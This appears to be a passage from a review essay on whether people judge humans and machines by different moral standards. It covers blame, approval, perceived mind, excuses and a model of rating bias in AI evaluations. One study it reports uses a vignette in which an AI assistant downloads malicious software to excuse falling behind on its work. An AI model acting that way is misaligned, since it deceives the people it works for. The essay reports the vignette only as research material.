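Crashes complicate the comparison further because people can blame several parties at once. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) summarizes experiments that seem to contradict Bonnefon and colleagues' report that people blame self-driving cars more harshly. In a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, people blamed a self-driving car more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver. The car's autonomy increased blame most for its manufacturer and the government. In a 2020 study by Pöllänen and colleagues, people also blamed the self-driving car less than the human driver.

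These results may be compatible. When a person crashes an ordinary car, the driver is the obvious one to blame, but when a self-driving car crashes, people can divide the blame among the car, the company that built it, the regulator that allowed it on the road and perhaps the person in the seat. A researcher who compares the car alone with the driver may find people lenient, while one who counts all the blame on the machine's side may find them harsh. Anyone who claims that people blame self-driving cars "more" or "less" therefore needs to specify who or what receives the blame.

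The difference in blame also depends on whether the story presents the crash as a choice. According to Dawtry and Callan, when a self-driving car explicitly chooses the harmful action, people have blamed it about as much as a human driver who made the same choice. Most real injuries involving robots happen in industry during routine work, and an onlooker may not be able to tell whether the machine "decided" anything.

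Dawtry and Callan found that participants blamed a machine more for an accident when it was called an "autonomous robot". They wrote 24 stories about accidents, such as one in which a sharp metal rod on a production line impales a worker's shoulder, and varied only whether the story attributed the accident to an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". On a seven-point scale, 145 participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine, and a second group of 143 blamed it 0.35 points more. Participants in the first experiment blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both cases. The experiments included no matched human who caused the accident, but they suggest that the size of a difference between human and machine could depend partly on which word a researcher uses for the machine.

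Asking what a car *may* do gives another result. Giroux and colleagues describe research by Gill on whether a car may harm a pedestrian to protect the person inside. People found this more permissible when a self-driving car made the decision than when they imagined making it themselves, though the difference shrank when several pedestrians or a child would be hurt. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally demand that machines be more utilitarian or self-sacrificing than humans. However, participants may have been stricter with themselves than they would be with another driver.

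The best-known evidence that people want utilitarian cars is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people from over 200 countries said what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. They preferred the car to save more lives. But like the Finnish survey about the robot lifeguard, this shows only what people want from a machine, not whether they want something different from a human. Someone who wants a car to save five pedestrians instead of one may want the same from a human driver.

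### Insults, unfairness and disobedience

Most wrongdoing involves neither a dilemma nor a death. Maninger and Shank studied a wider range of acts in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (2022). They used moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments in different cultures rest on a few basic concerns. Violations of these concerns are harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression.

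In their second experiment, 281 online participants each read six one-sentence scenes, one for each kind of violation. The culprit was always human for some participants and always artificial for the others. In one scene, a weight-loss kiosk, or the worker at one, tells a woman how fat she looks in her jeans. In another, a robot or human referee makes bad calls to help a favored team. Participants rated how wrong the behavior was and how much they blamed the culprit, both on five-point scales.

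Participants considered the machines' behavior only slightly less wrong than the humans' (3.41 against 3.56), but they blamed the machines far less (2.34 against 3.88), a gap about ten times as large. The same people judged the same scenes, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from the question asked. They also thought the machines had less ability to change what happened, and they called the behavior intentional in 44% of cases for machines and 82% for humans.

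This is the opposite of the result for a robot that leaves the switch alone, and I would not average the two.

The kind of machine probably explains part of the contrast. The miners' robot is an advanced device that explicitly makes a decision, whereas several of Maninger and Shank's machines are everyday systems, such as a voting booth or an automated personnel system. Maninger and Shank's average for machines may also include low ratings from people who refuse to blame a machine at all, whom Malle's group usually leaves out.

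Participants considered harm and subversion less wrong when a machine committed them, but they made no clear distinction for the other four kinds of violation. The gap was largest for subversion, where 39% saw nothing wrong in the machine's behavior, compared with 18% for the human's. But these scenes were not perfectly matched. The worker walks away while the boss questions their work, which defies authority, whereas the robot moves away while its user questions its work and may simply be faulty.

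Maninger and Shank then adjusted statistically for how wrong, intentional and avoidable people thought each act was. After this adjustment, people blamed machines somewhat more than humans for unfairness and somewhat less for betrayal. But people rarely saw the machine and the human as equally able to avoid the act, so the adjusted result doesn't mean that they blamed unfair machines more in practice.

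The question asked also matters for discrimination. According to work by Bigman and colleagues, cited by Maninger and Shank, people are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a human does because they are reluctant to think of a machine as prejudiced. In Maninger and Shank's own scenarios of unfairness, however, people considered the act about equally wrong whether a human or a machine did it (p = .90). Those scenarios involved bribery and favoritism, not race or sex, so they don't directly test the result for discrimination. But the two findings are compatible, because someone can think that a hiring program that rejects women is doing something just as wrong as a manager who does so, and still be angrier at the manager.

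People can also judge an act more wrong when a machine does it. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer in which a human or a robot unknowingly risked polluting groundwater. When no harm resulted, people judged the robot's action more wrong than the human's.

Sundvall and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Bigman and Gray that people consider robots less suitable than humans to make moral decisions, whatever the decision and its outcome. This general aversion doesn't determine how people judge a particular decision once a machine has made it, since robots lost approval for turning Andy's ventilator off but not for leaving it on.

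### Praise and credit

Researchers know much less about how people judge machines that do something good. Maninger and Shank note this gap and suggest studying good deeds with scenes like theirs. They also mention a 2020 study by Jaime Banks, in which people evaluated humans and machines that had spoken for or against a position in a moral dilemma. By their summary, people's moral evaluations did not depend on whether a human or a machine had spoken. This is useful evidence about machines that talk about morality, but it doesn't show how much credit people would give a robot for pulling someone out of the water.

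Sundvall and colleagues asked how much praise the lifeguard deserved in their three largest experiments, along with six other questions, including ones about wrongness, blame, punishment and harm. When they combined all seven answers into one score, they found essentially the same pattern as for acceptability. But a combined score can hide a different result for praise, because the other six answers make up most of it.

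Laakasuo and colleagues mention the possibility that people judge robots more harshly because they expect them to make better decisions than humans, and so take a robot's right decisions for granted and blame it more for wrong ones. If so, robots should receive less praise than humans for the same good decision. People approved almost equally of humans and robots that saved the innocent party, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because people can approve of a decision without praising it. For example, they approve of a bus driver who stops at a red light, but don't usually praise the driver for it.

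### Dealing with machines directly

Nearly all of these experiments asked people to judge an agent in a short story. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people interacted, or imagined interacting, with a human or an artificial partner. The two partners performed equally well. The researchers could combine results from 146 of the studies.

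Most of these results concern how people *treat* machines, not how they judge them. People were less generous and helpful toward artificial partners (*g* = −0.65) and felt less bound by moral standards when dealing with them (*g* = −0.38). Giroux and colleagues found that people were less willing to report a checkout error to an AI than to a human cashier, and felt less guilty about keeping quiet. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference in how much people relied on human and artificial partners when taking risks (*g* = −0.02).

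In the result closest to moral judgment, people across 12 studies held artificial partners less responsible than human ones for what happened (*g* = −0.51). This agrees with the lower blame in Maninger and Shank's scenes, but the measure combines credit and blame, so it can't show whether people treat credit and blame alike.

The difference was larger in the nine online studies with imagined interactions (*g* = −0.63) than in the three laboratory studies with real ones (*g* = −0.19, not significant). Short stories may exaggerate the difference, but three laboratory studies are very few, and their results are compatible with anything from a moderate difference to a small one in the opposite direction. The setting could also explain the result, since all the imagined interactions took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory.

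The table below lists the main comparisons. Sizes in points are differences between average ratings on the stated scale. A dash means the result comes from a summary that gives no figure.

| Setting | Judgment | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' dilemma with the chute, agent does nothing (Komatsu and colleagues) | Blame | Robot blamed more | 9.4 points out of 100; *d* = .36 |
| Sea rescue, guilty party saved (Sundvall and colleagues) | Mainly approval or acceptability | Robot judged more harshly | *g* = −0.29 |
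| Sea rescue, innocent party saved (Sundvall and colleagues) | Mainly approval or acceptability | No clear difference | *g* = −0.06 |
| Comatose patient, ventilator turned off (Laakasuo and colleagues) | Approval | Robot approved of less | 0.52 to 0.76 points on a 7-point scale |
| Comatose patient, ventilator left on (Laakasuo and colleagues) | Approval | Usually no clear difference; robot approved of less when both doctors are competent | 0.47 points on a 7-point scale when both are competent |
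| Conscious patient asks to die, respirator removed (Laakasuo and colleagues) | Approval | No clear difference | 0.29 points on a 7-point scale, not significant |
| Conscious patient asks to die, three other acts (Laakasuo and colleagues) | Approval | Robot approved of less | At least 0.44 points on a 7-point scale |
| Road accident, car compared with human driver (Dawtry and Callan) | Blame | Car blamed less; about equal when it explicitly chooses the harm | – |
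| Discrimination (Bonnefon and colleagues) | Outrage | Less outrage at the machine | – |
| Six kinds of moral violation (Maninger and Shank) | Wrongness | Machine's act slightly less wrong | 0.15 points on a 5-point scale |
| Six kinds of moral violation (Maninger and Shank) | Blame | Machine blamed much less | 1.54 points on a 5-point scale |
| Real or imagined interaction with a partner (Zhou and colleagues) | Responsibility, including credit | Machine held less responsible | *g* = −0.51 |

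## Why people judge humans and machines differently

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people are harsher on machines in some settings and more lenient in others, and no single one is likely to explain both. People may think a machine has too little of a mind to be allowed to make moral decisions, or attribute less knowledge and intention to it. They may think of excuses for a person that they don't think of for a robot, doubt that a machine is competent, or hold one AI's misconduct against all AIs.

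Some of the evidence comes from *mediation analyses*. Researchers measure a suspected cause, such as how much mind people see in a machine, and calculate how much of the gap between judgments of humans and machines disappears once they account for it. This can't establish causation, because someone who dislikes a machine's decision may rate its mind lower as a result. Researchers get stronger evidence by manipulating the suspected cause, for instance by telling randomly chosen participants that a machine can plan and telling the rest that it can't. But these descriptions may change other beliefs as well.

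### Perceived mind

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, from *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as fear and pain. People usually credit machines with some agency and almost no experience. If they think a moral decision requires both, they will object to a machine making it.

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested whether people object to machines making such decisions in nine studies of online participants from the United States and Canada. Participants said whether it was appropriate for a human or a machine to make a decision, whether that agent should make it, and whether it should be forbidden to, and their answers were combined into a five-point permissibility score. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33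 and a computer program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80. The gap remained when participants knew that the decision had turned out well, so they weren't objecting only because they expected machines to get worse results. After a risky operation had saved a child from paralysis, the doctor who had decided on it scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71.

In five of the studies, participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. They gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. Controlling for these ratings reduced the gap in permissibility by about 60%, and in several of the other studies there was no detectable gap left. When the operation succeeded, only agency clearly explained part of the difference.

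One result is a reason to interpret these mediation analyses cautiously. In a study of a drone strike, participants attributed more mind to the decision-makers when the strike succeeded than when it killed four children, although the descriptions of the decision-makers were the same. Ratings of mind may therefore partly reflect what people think of the outcome.

Bigman and Gray varied a machine's apparent experience, or capacity to feel, in one study. They played 240 participants a recording of a medical computer that either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said expressively that it did. Participants rated permissibility at 2.29 for the flat voice and 2.43 for the expressive one, not a significant difference. But they rated even the expressive computer's experience at only 1.95 out of 5, so the study hardly tests what would happen if people believed a machine could feel. The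 researchers also suspect that the emotional computer unsettled people, which could have canceled out any benefit.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, varied agency and experience separately. Their 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. By changing a few words, the researchers described the machine as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants then judged Alice's conduct in nine scenes. In one she digs through an unmarked grave with an excavator, and in another she consistently gives women smaller raises. They rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was, and the researchers fitted this equation to the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

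wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention + a constant

| Who Alice was | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machine (all four descriptions) | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |

People judged humans more by their intentions and machines more by the harm done. For an act of moderate harm (0.5 on the scale), going from completely unintentional to completely intentional raised predicted wrongness by 0.49 for a human and 0.30 for a machine. For a moderately intentional act, going from harmless to extremely harmful raised it by 0.32 for a human and 0.41 for a machine. Describing the machine as having more agency moved people's judgments closer to how they judged humans, but describing it as having more experience did not.

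This is the best evidence that perceived agency causes some of the difference, but it concerns how people weigh harm and intention, not how severely they judge. People might judge a machine with more agency more harshly for deliberate harm and more leniently for accidents. Harm and intention also accounted for less of the variation in wrongness ratings for the machines (27%) than for the human (51%), although mixing four kinds of machine may have lowered the machines' figure.

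Perceived experience may matter more for blame than perceived agency. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for real-life incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas, among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. The AI received 8% on average. Each extra point of perceived experience on a seven-point scale was correlated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with about one for each extra point of perceived agency. In two further studies, Joo manipulated perceived mind and found that increasing it increased blame. However, the first of these gave the AI a name, an age, a dog and a favorite movie, which makes it seem more human in general, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of agency.

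Machines' lack of mind also doesn't easily explain why the difference in how people judge humans and machines depends on the decision. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that a general aversion to machines making decisions should affect all their decisions equally. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine is a suitable decision-maker, not whether its decision was right, so both findings can be true.

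### Guilty knowledge and intention

People blame those who knew what they were doing. They might blame machines less than humans because they doubt that a machine knows or intends anything. Lawyers call the mental states that make someone culpable *mens rea*, or a guilty mind.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and spreads a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI. In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. In half the versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill, while in the others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was hurt.

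Knowledge had by far the largest effect. Participants judged Jarvis's action more wrong and blamed Jarvis more when Jarvis knew, and this was broadly true of all three agents. They also attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. When the researchers let them make the weaker claim that the robot only "knew", in scare quotes, they mostly didn't. This helps to explain why people blame robots at all, but not why they blame robots and humans differently, since they attribute knowledge to both about equally.

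When people fell ill, participants nonetheless blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. If the robot had known about the pollution, they even blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense a danger in blaming a robot for real harm, because the humans responsible could then escape blame. This is a conjecture, since the two researchers asked participants only about the robot and not about anyone behind it.

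Participants blamed the company almost exactly as they blamed the employee, even though a company has no body or feelings of its own. Lacking feelings is therefore not enough to reduce blame. But a company consists of people who can know things and be held responsible, and participants may have been blaming those people.

Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* reports a related experiment, with 347 participants, that varied how much the robot, Jarvis, could understand. Every version of Jarvis was aware of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The simplest had concepts for potatoes, dollars and crop yields but not for pollution or human health. A more advanced version had concepts for those too, and could form hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced version also had something like emotions.

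Participants considered the simplest robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it less. The emotions made no detectable difference, and people judged the act about equally wrong whichever robot did it. The researchers varied the robots' abilities experimentally, so the results show that blame depends on what people think a machine understands. They don't show which kind of understanding matters, because the researchers added the concept of pollution and the insight into people's minds together. The experiment also didn't include a human, so it can't show how much of a gap between humans and machines this would explain.

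Participants also thought the farming company was more reckless, and its decision to use the robot more wrong, when it used the simplest robot. They tended to blame the company more too, but that result was just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Meier and colleagues similarly found that blame for one agent reduced blame for the other, whether the agents were humans or machines.

Differences in perceived intention probably explain more when the story doesn't say what the agent was thinking. In Maninger and Shank's scenes of everyday misconduct, people saw far less intention in the machines' behavior than in the humans', and they blamed the machines far less. Participants who read about Jarvis, by contrast, were told what he knew. But seeing less intention in machines can't explain why people blame a robot more than a repairman for deciding to leave the switch alone.

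### Excuses

People may blame the robot more for not diverting the train because they can more easily excuse the repairman. They may think that both should divert it, but partly excuse the repairman because they can imagine that he couldn't bring himself to kill a man. No such reason comes to mind for the robot.

The best evidence for this kind of explanation concerns a different excuse, obedience to orders. In Malle, Magar and Scheutz's drone experiments, reported in *AI in the Sky*, canceling the strike increased blame for the pilot more than for the machines. The researchers suggested that people might think the pilot had a stronger duty to launch, or might accept different justifications from the pilot than from the machines.

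To test whether people think humans and machines should make different choices, researchers asked new participants what the agent should do before revealing its decision. When the agent was a pilot or an AI, 83% wanted the strike, compared with 80% when it was an autonomous drone. The remaining possibility was that people see different justifications for the decisions of humans and machines. Military and legal commanders had approved the strike, so pilots who launched it could say they were following orders, while those who canceled it were going against their commanders. People may see a machine as less a part of the chain of command.

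In their third study, Malle and colleagues changed how independent each agent appeared. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for canceling fell from more than 20 points out of 100 to 8.5. When they called the drone "autonomous" only once, the pattern of blame no longer differed significantly between the drone and the pilot. Both results fit the explanation, but the evidence is tentative, as the researchers themselves say. The change for the pilot was not quite significant (p = .07), and failing to find a difference doesn't establish that people judged the drone and the pilot alike.

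The experiment did not vary the pilot's reluctance to kill, so extending the explanation to the repairman requires a further inference. That inference has some support from related work by Hong, described by Stuart and Kneer, in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, perhaps because they could identify with the human. Researchers could test it directly by describing a repairman who lets four people die without qualms and checking whether he loses his advantage over the robot.

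Excuses can't easily explain the results for Andy, the comatose patient. People generally preferred turning off his ventilator, so a doctor who does that has little to excuse, yet the robot lost approval for it. The explanation is also rather flexible, because the excuse can be obedience when people go easy on a pilot who fires and reluctance when they go easy on a repairman who doesn't act. To make predictions from it, researchers would have to find out which excuses people accept before looking at whom they blame.

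### Competence and explanations

Doubts about competence fit Andy's case better. Turning off a ventilator is irreversible, whereas leaving it on gives a misdiagnosed patient a chance. If people trust a robot's prognosis less than a doctor's, they have reason to want the robot to leave the ventilator on. Laakasuo and colleagues consider this interpretation, and the gap for turning off the ventilator nearly disappeared when they described both doctors as competent.

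But if doubts about competence caused the gap, the reassuring description should have helped the robot more than the human. It raised approval of both across the two decisions, with no significant extra benefit for the robot (p = .31). A new gap also opened for leaving the ventilator on, even though this is the cautious choice, which people should accept from a doctor they distrust. In earlier work on forced medication, some of the same researchers found that the gap persisted when both human and robot were competent and shrank when both were incompetent, the reverse of what doubts about competence would predict. Competence clearly affects approval, but its effect on the gap seems to depend on the story in ways nobody can yet predict.

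Explanations had a smaller effect. In the last of these experiments, the robot used either a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, or one it couldn't, such as a deep neural network. It also reported a past accuracy between 77% and 97%. Participants noticed the difference in methods, rating the explainable ones 79 for explainability and the others 48. But whether the method was explainable accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval, and the researchers estimated that about 12 percentage points of accuracy would make up for the lack of an explanation. The abstract still gives limited explainability as part of the reason for the gap, although this experiment included no human doctor to compare with the robot.

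Bigman and Gray found that information about competence affected people's judgments only when they chose directly between a human and a machine. They asked 201 participants whether a doctor or a computer should decide on a child's operation. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. But when different participants each judged only one decision-maker, raising its success rate from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on how permissible they found it for that decision-maker to decide, even though everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A machine's success rate on its own may therefore do little to change how people judge it.

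### Treating all AIs alike

People may also judge an AI by what other AIs have done. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied this *moral spillover*, in which attitudes toward one individual carry over to a group. In the study's story, an assistant either does routine work or downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely the assistant and its group were to act morally and immorally, and how much moral concern they deserved.

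In the first study, with 720 participants, misconduct by an unnamed chatbot assistant damaged the reputation of chatbot assistants about as much as misconduct by an unnamed human assistant damaged that of human personal assistants. The second study, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and measured opinions of AIs and humans in general. Misconduct by one AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but misconduct by one human did not significantly affect their opinion of humans.

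The researchers varied the misconduct experimentally, so they could show that it caused the spillover. It is less certain why the spillover was wider for AI. The researchers suggest that people may see AIs as an outside group whose members are much the same. But people have met thousands of humans and far fewer AIs, so they learn little about humanity from one bad assistant and could learn more about AI. Manoli and colleagues cite similar results from outside morality. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, an AI's mistake over welfare payments affected views of other AIs more than a human official's mistake affected views of other humans.

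Spillover could make people start with a lower opinion of the next AI they judge, but it doesn't explain harsher judgments of the AI that did wrong. In the second study, participants judged that AI less harshly than the human. A bad reputation, like a general aversion to machines, should also count against everything an AI does, not just some of its choices.

### Mistaken beliefs, real differences and values

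An evaluator's response to a gap between judgments of humans and machines should depend on the reason for the gap. Raters may be mistaken about the machine, they may be right that the two agents differ, or they may agree on the facts but value different things in humans and machines.

If raters mark an AI down because they wrongly assume that it makes more mistakes than a human, the evaluator can correct them. The results on success rates suggest doing this by showing both track records side by side. The evaluator can also correct raters who wrongly assume that a drone is outside the chain of command, or who hold a chatbot's faults against an unrelated system. But it is reasonable to distrust one copy of a model because another copy was faulty, since the two are likely to share their faults.

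It makes no sense to correct raters when the human and the machine really do differ. If the repairman was terrified and the robot had nothing comparable to overcome, people who excuse only the repairman are responding to the facts. Those facts may or may not justify a separate standard, but the evaluator should at least state them for both agents. Leaving them out would hide the reason for the gap and let raters each imagine their own version.

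Other raters may accept every fact about a machine and still want a person to decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. Some may have doubted the computer's ability, but others may think a human should answer for a decision that could kill a child. More information won't change that view, and the evaluator has no reason to treat it as an error. It is better to ask about it separately, so that it doesn't affect the score for how well the AI behaved.

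When people judge a machine by the mind they think it has, it can be hard to separate their accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and values. A rater who says a parole computer can't feel compassion is probably right, while one who thinks it can't look ahead may be mistaken. The belief that whoever decides on parole *ought* to feel compassion is a value. All three lower the same permissibility score. To separate them, researchers would have to ask raters what they think the machine can do, tell them what it can actually do, and then measure how much of the gap between scores for humans and machines remains.

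## How a difference in standards distorts a comparison

The gap between judgments of humans and machines can affect an evaluation in different ways, whatever its cause. If raters mark every AI answer down by the same amount, an evaluator can correct for the deduction once its size is known. But if they want an AI to make different choices from a person, the distortion is harder to correct because it depends on which dilemmas are in the test.

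### A simple model of ratings

Suppose raters read answers to a set of dilemmas, each labelled as the work of a human or an AI, and score them out of 100. A simple model of each score is

rating = quality + *t*·L + *b*·u + *g*·L·u + error

L is 1 if the label names an AI and 0 if it names a human. u is 1 if the answer is utilitarian and 0 if it isn't. Quality covers everything else that raters reward equally whoever wrote the answer, such as getting the facts right and noticing who would be hurt. Error is the chance variation between raters, which averages to zero over many raters.

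The other letters are fixed numbers, which may be positive or negative:

- *b* is what raters add for a utilitarian choice when a human makes it.
- *t* is what they add for the AI label, whatever the choice.
- *g* is what they add on top of both when an AI makes the utilitarian choice. It measures how far their standard for an AI differs from their standard for a person.

| | Other choice (u = 0) | Utilitarian choice (u = 1) |
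|---|---|---|
| Human (L = 0) | quality | quality + *b* |
| AI (L = 1) | quality + *t* | quality + *t* + *b* + *g* |

Suppose the human and the AI give identical answers and make the utilitarian choice in a share *p* of the dilemmas. Quality and *b* cancel out, so the AI's average rating minus the human's is *t* + *g*·*p*. This difference should be zero, since the answers are the same.

If *g* is zero, the gap equals *t* for any set of dilemmas, so an evaluator who knows that the label lowers an AI's score by 10 points can add 10 points back. If *g* is not zero, no single correction works for every test. With *t* = −10 and *g* = 20, the AI finishes 10 points behind when neither agent ever makes the utilitarian choice, level when both make it half the time, and 10 points ahead when both always make it. Recruiting more raters won't remove this distortion, since that only reduces the error.

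The share *p* depends on the dilemmas as well as on the agents. Many people who would divert a train onto one person would not push someone off a footbridge in front of it, so a test with more footbridge cases will usually have a lower *p*. Two evaluators with the same raters and the same AI could therefore choose different but reasonable sets of dilemmas and reach opposite conclusions about whether the AI behaves better than people.

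In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 British adults about the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split £10 and the other must accept the split. Either the player chose the split or a language model chose it on the player's behalf. Participants rated how socially appropriate each of 11 possible splits was, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group. They rated the language model's splits as less appropriate than a person's by a roughly constant amount, but the most common response did not shift.

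This looks more like *t* than *g*, though the deduction may not have been constant, since ratings could fall further for stingy splits than for equal ones without changing the most common answer. The deduction also doesn't seem to apply to every role. In a second experiment, the other player could reject the split, leaving both with nothing, and people considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a person. A correction estimated from machines that divide money would therefore be wrong for machines that reject unfair offers.

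People may also have different standards for features other than the utilitarian choice. Chen and Xie cite work by Kneer and Viehoff (2025) on distributing scarce resources, in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. This is the reverse of the 2015 claim about robots and trains. An evaluation that included both trains and scarce medicines might need a positive *g* for one and a negative *g* for the other, and an average over both could be close to zero while misdescribing each.

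### A ranking that reverses

Real percentages can show how such a reversal works. In the wrongness experiment by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, 49% of participants said it was wrong for the repairman to divert the train and 13% said so of the robot. For leaving the switch alone, the figures were 15% and 30%. Suppose an evaluator tests a human and a robot on many such cases, and both divert the train in the same share *p* of them. The expected percentage of judgments of "wrong" is then

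human: 15 + 34*p*

robot: 30 − 17*p*

| Share of cases in which both divert | Human judged wrong | Robot judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| 0.5 | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.8 | 42.2% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 49.0% | 13.0% |

The lines cross where 15 + 34*p* = 30 − 17*p*, at *p* = 15/51, or about 0.29. The robot looks worse than the human below that share and better above it, although both have done the same things.

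In the model, *b* is 34, *t* is 15 and *g* is −51, where higher numbers now mean a worse judgment. Treating the gap as a fixed penalty gives an impossible result. An evaluator who measured the gap on cases where both agents left the switch alone would find a penalty of 15 points. Subtracting those 15 points from the robot's score on cases where both diverted the train would mean that −2% of participants judged the robot wrong.

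The crossing point is very uncertain. Each percentage comes from only about 40 people, and the 15-point gap for doing nothing has a margin of error of about 18 points. If the true gap were zero, the robot would look better in any test where the agents diverted the train at all. In Malle and Scheutz's last attempt to replicate the result, the same calculation puts the crossing at 0.36, but the gap never exceeds seven points in either direction.

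The better-replicated differences in blame don't always produce a crossing. In the chute experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, the robot received 9.4 points more blame than the human for doing nothing and 1.2 points more for intervening, so with identical conduct it would look worse whatever the value of *p*. If the robot's conduct were better in a way that would earn any agent five points less blame, it would still receive 4.4 points more blame than the human on a test where both did nothing, but 3.8 points less on one where both intervened. A difference in standards can therefore reverse the ranking of agents whose conduct differs, even if it never does so when their conduct is identical.

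### Measurement invariance and biased items

Test designers faced a version of this problem long before anyone rated robots. If an arithmetic exam includes a question about cricket scores, a pupil who knows cricket is more likely to get it right than a pupil who is equally good at arithmetic but doesn't know cricket. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, which means that people from two groups who are equal on what the test is supposed to measure have different chances of doing well on a particular item. It is a common way for measurement invariance to fail. Ye and colleagues note that test designers use statistical models to find such items and revise them.

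In a comparison of humans and AI, the items are dilemmas and the groups are the two kinds of agent. The bias comes from the raters, who apply different standards to the same answer. In the 2015 figures, the robot is favored by 36 points when both agents divert the train, and the human is favored by 15 when both leave the switch alone. If both divert the train in 29% of cases and leave the switch alone in the rest, these biases cancel out and the totals match. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would conclude that raters had treated both agents alike, even though they had favored one agent in every case.

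The usual methods for finding biased items would catch this but miss a fixed penalty. They typically compare people with similar total scores and check whether one group does better or worse on some item. If raters take 10 points off an AI on all 20 dilemmas, no dilemma stands out, and the AI appears to have given worse answers. The easy correction for *t* therefore requires measuring *t* some other way, such as by showing raters the same answers under both labels.

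Invariance can also fail without any raters. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. They compared the scores with the models' behavior on practical tasks. The morality task was to give advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance. The models answered fairly consistently when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. None of the questionnaires predicted behavior well. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more prejudice in the tasks.

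Seventeen models are too few to estimate such correlations precisely, but the result is a good reason not to interpret a model's questionnaire score as we would a person's. Someone who strongly agrees that it can never be right to kill a human being is presumably reporting a conviction. The same answer from a model may be weak evidence of the advice it will give. Removing labels would not solve this, because identical scores from a person and a model would still be evidence of different things.

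### Good for a machine, good for a person

Raters can also change the meaning of the scale without noticing. In 1991, Monica Biernat, Melvin Manis and Thomas Nelson proposed a *shifting-standards model*, in which people judge members of a social group against what they expect of that group. *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains* (Biernat and Danaher, 2011) gives the example of height. People estimated that men described as "tall" were almost eight inches taller than women described as "tall". People also assumed that a father described as a "good parent" did less child care than a mother described the same way.

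Raters can use the same word while applying different standards, so a rating can hide what the rater believes. Biernat and Manis (1994), in *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments*, contrast such subjective ratings with more objective scales, whose units mean the same for everyone. The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. In one study that Biernat and Danaher describe, people judged a woman to be a better chief of staff than a man, but expected the man to score higher on tests of job skills.

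If raters treat machines this way, they could use the same score on a seven-point scale to mean "good for a machine" and "good for a person". Raters who expect a chatbot's condolences to be clumsy might give an adequate message 6 out of 7 when they think a chatbot wrote it and 5 when they think a person did. In the model, *t* would be positive because raters have a low opinion of chatbots' compassion, but an evaluator might conclude that they have a high one. The sign of *t* on a subjective scale therefore doesn't show which agent raters consider more ethical.

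The result may also depend on whether people rate each subject separately or choose between them. According to the Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment*, people may rate a woman as more aggressive than a comparable man because they expect less aggression from women, but tend to pick the man when asked which of the two is more aggressive. Similarly, raters might give a chatbot higher marks than a person when they judge each separately, but still choose the person's answer when they see both.

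Biernat's research compares groups of people, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. But it would help explain why a computer's success rate affected Bigman and Gray's participants only when they chose between the computer and a doctor. Perhaps those who judged the computer alone compared it with what they expected of a computer.

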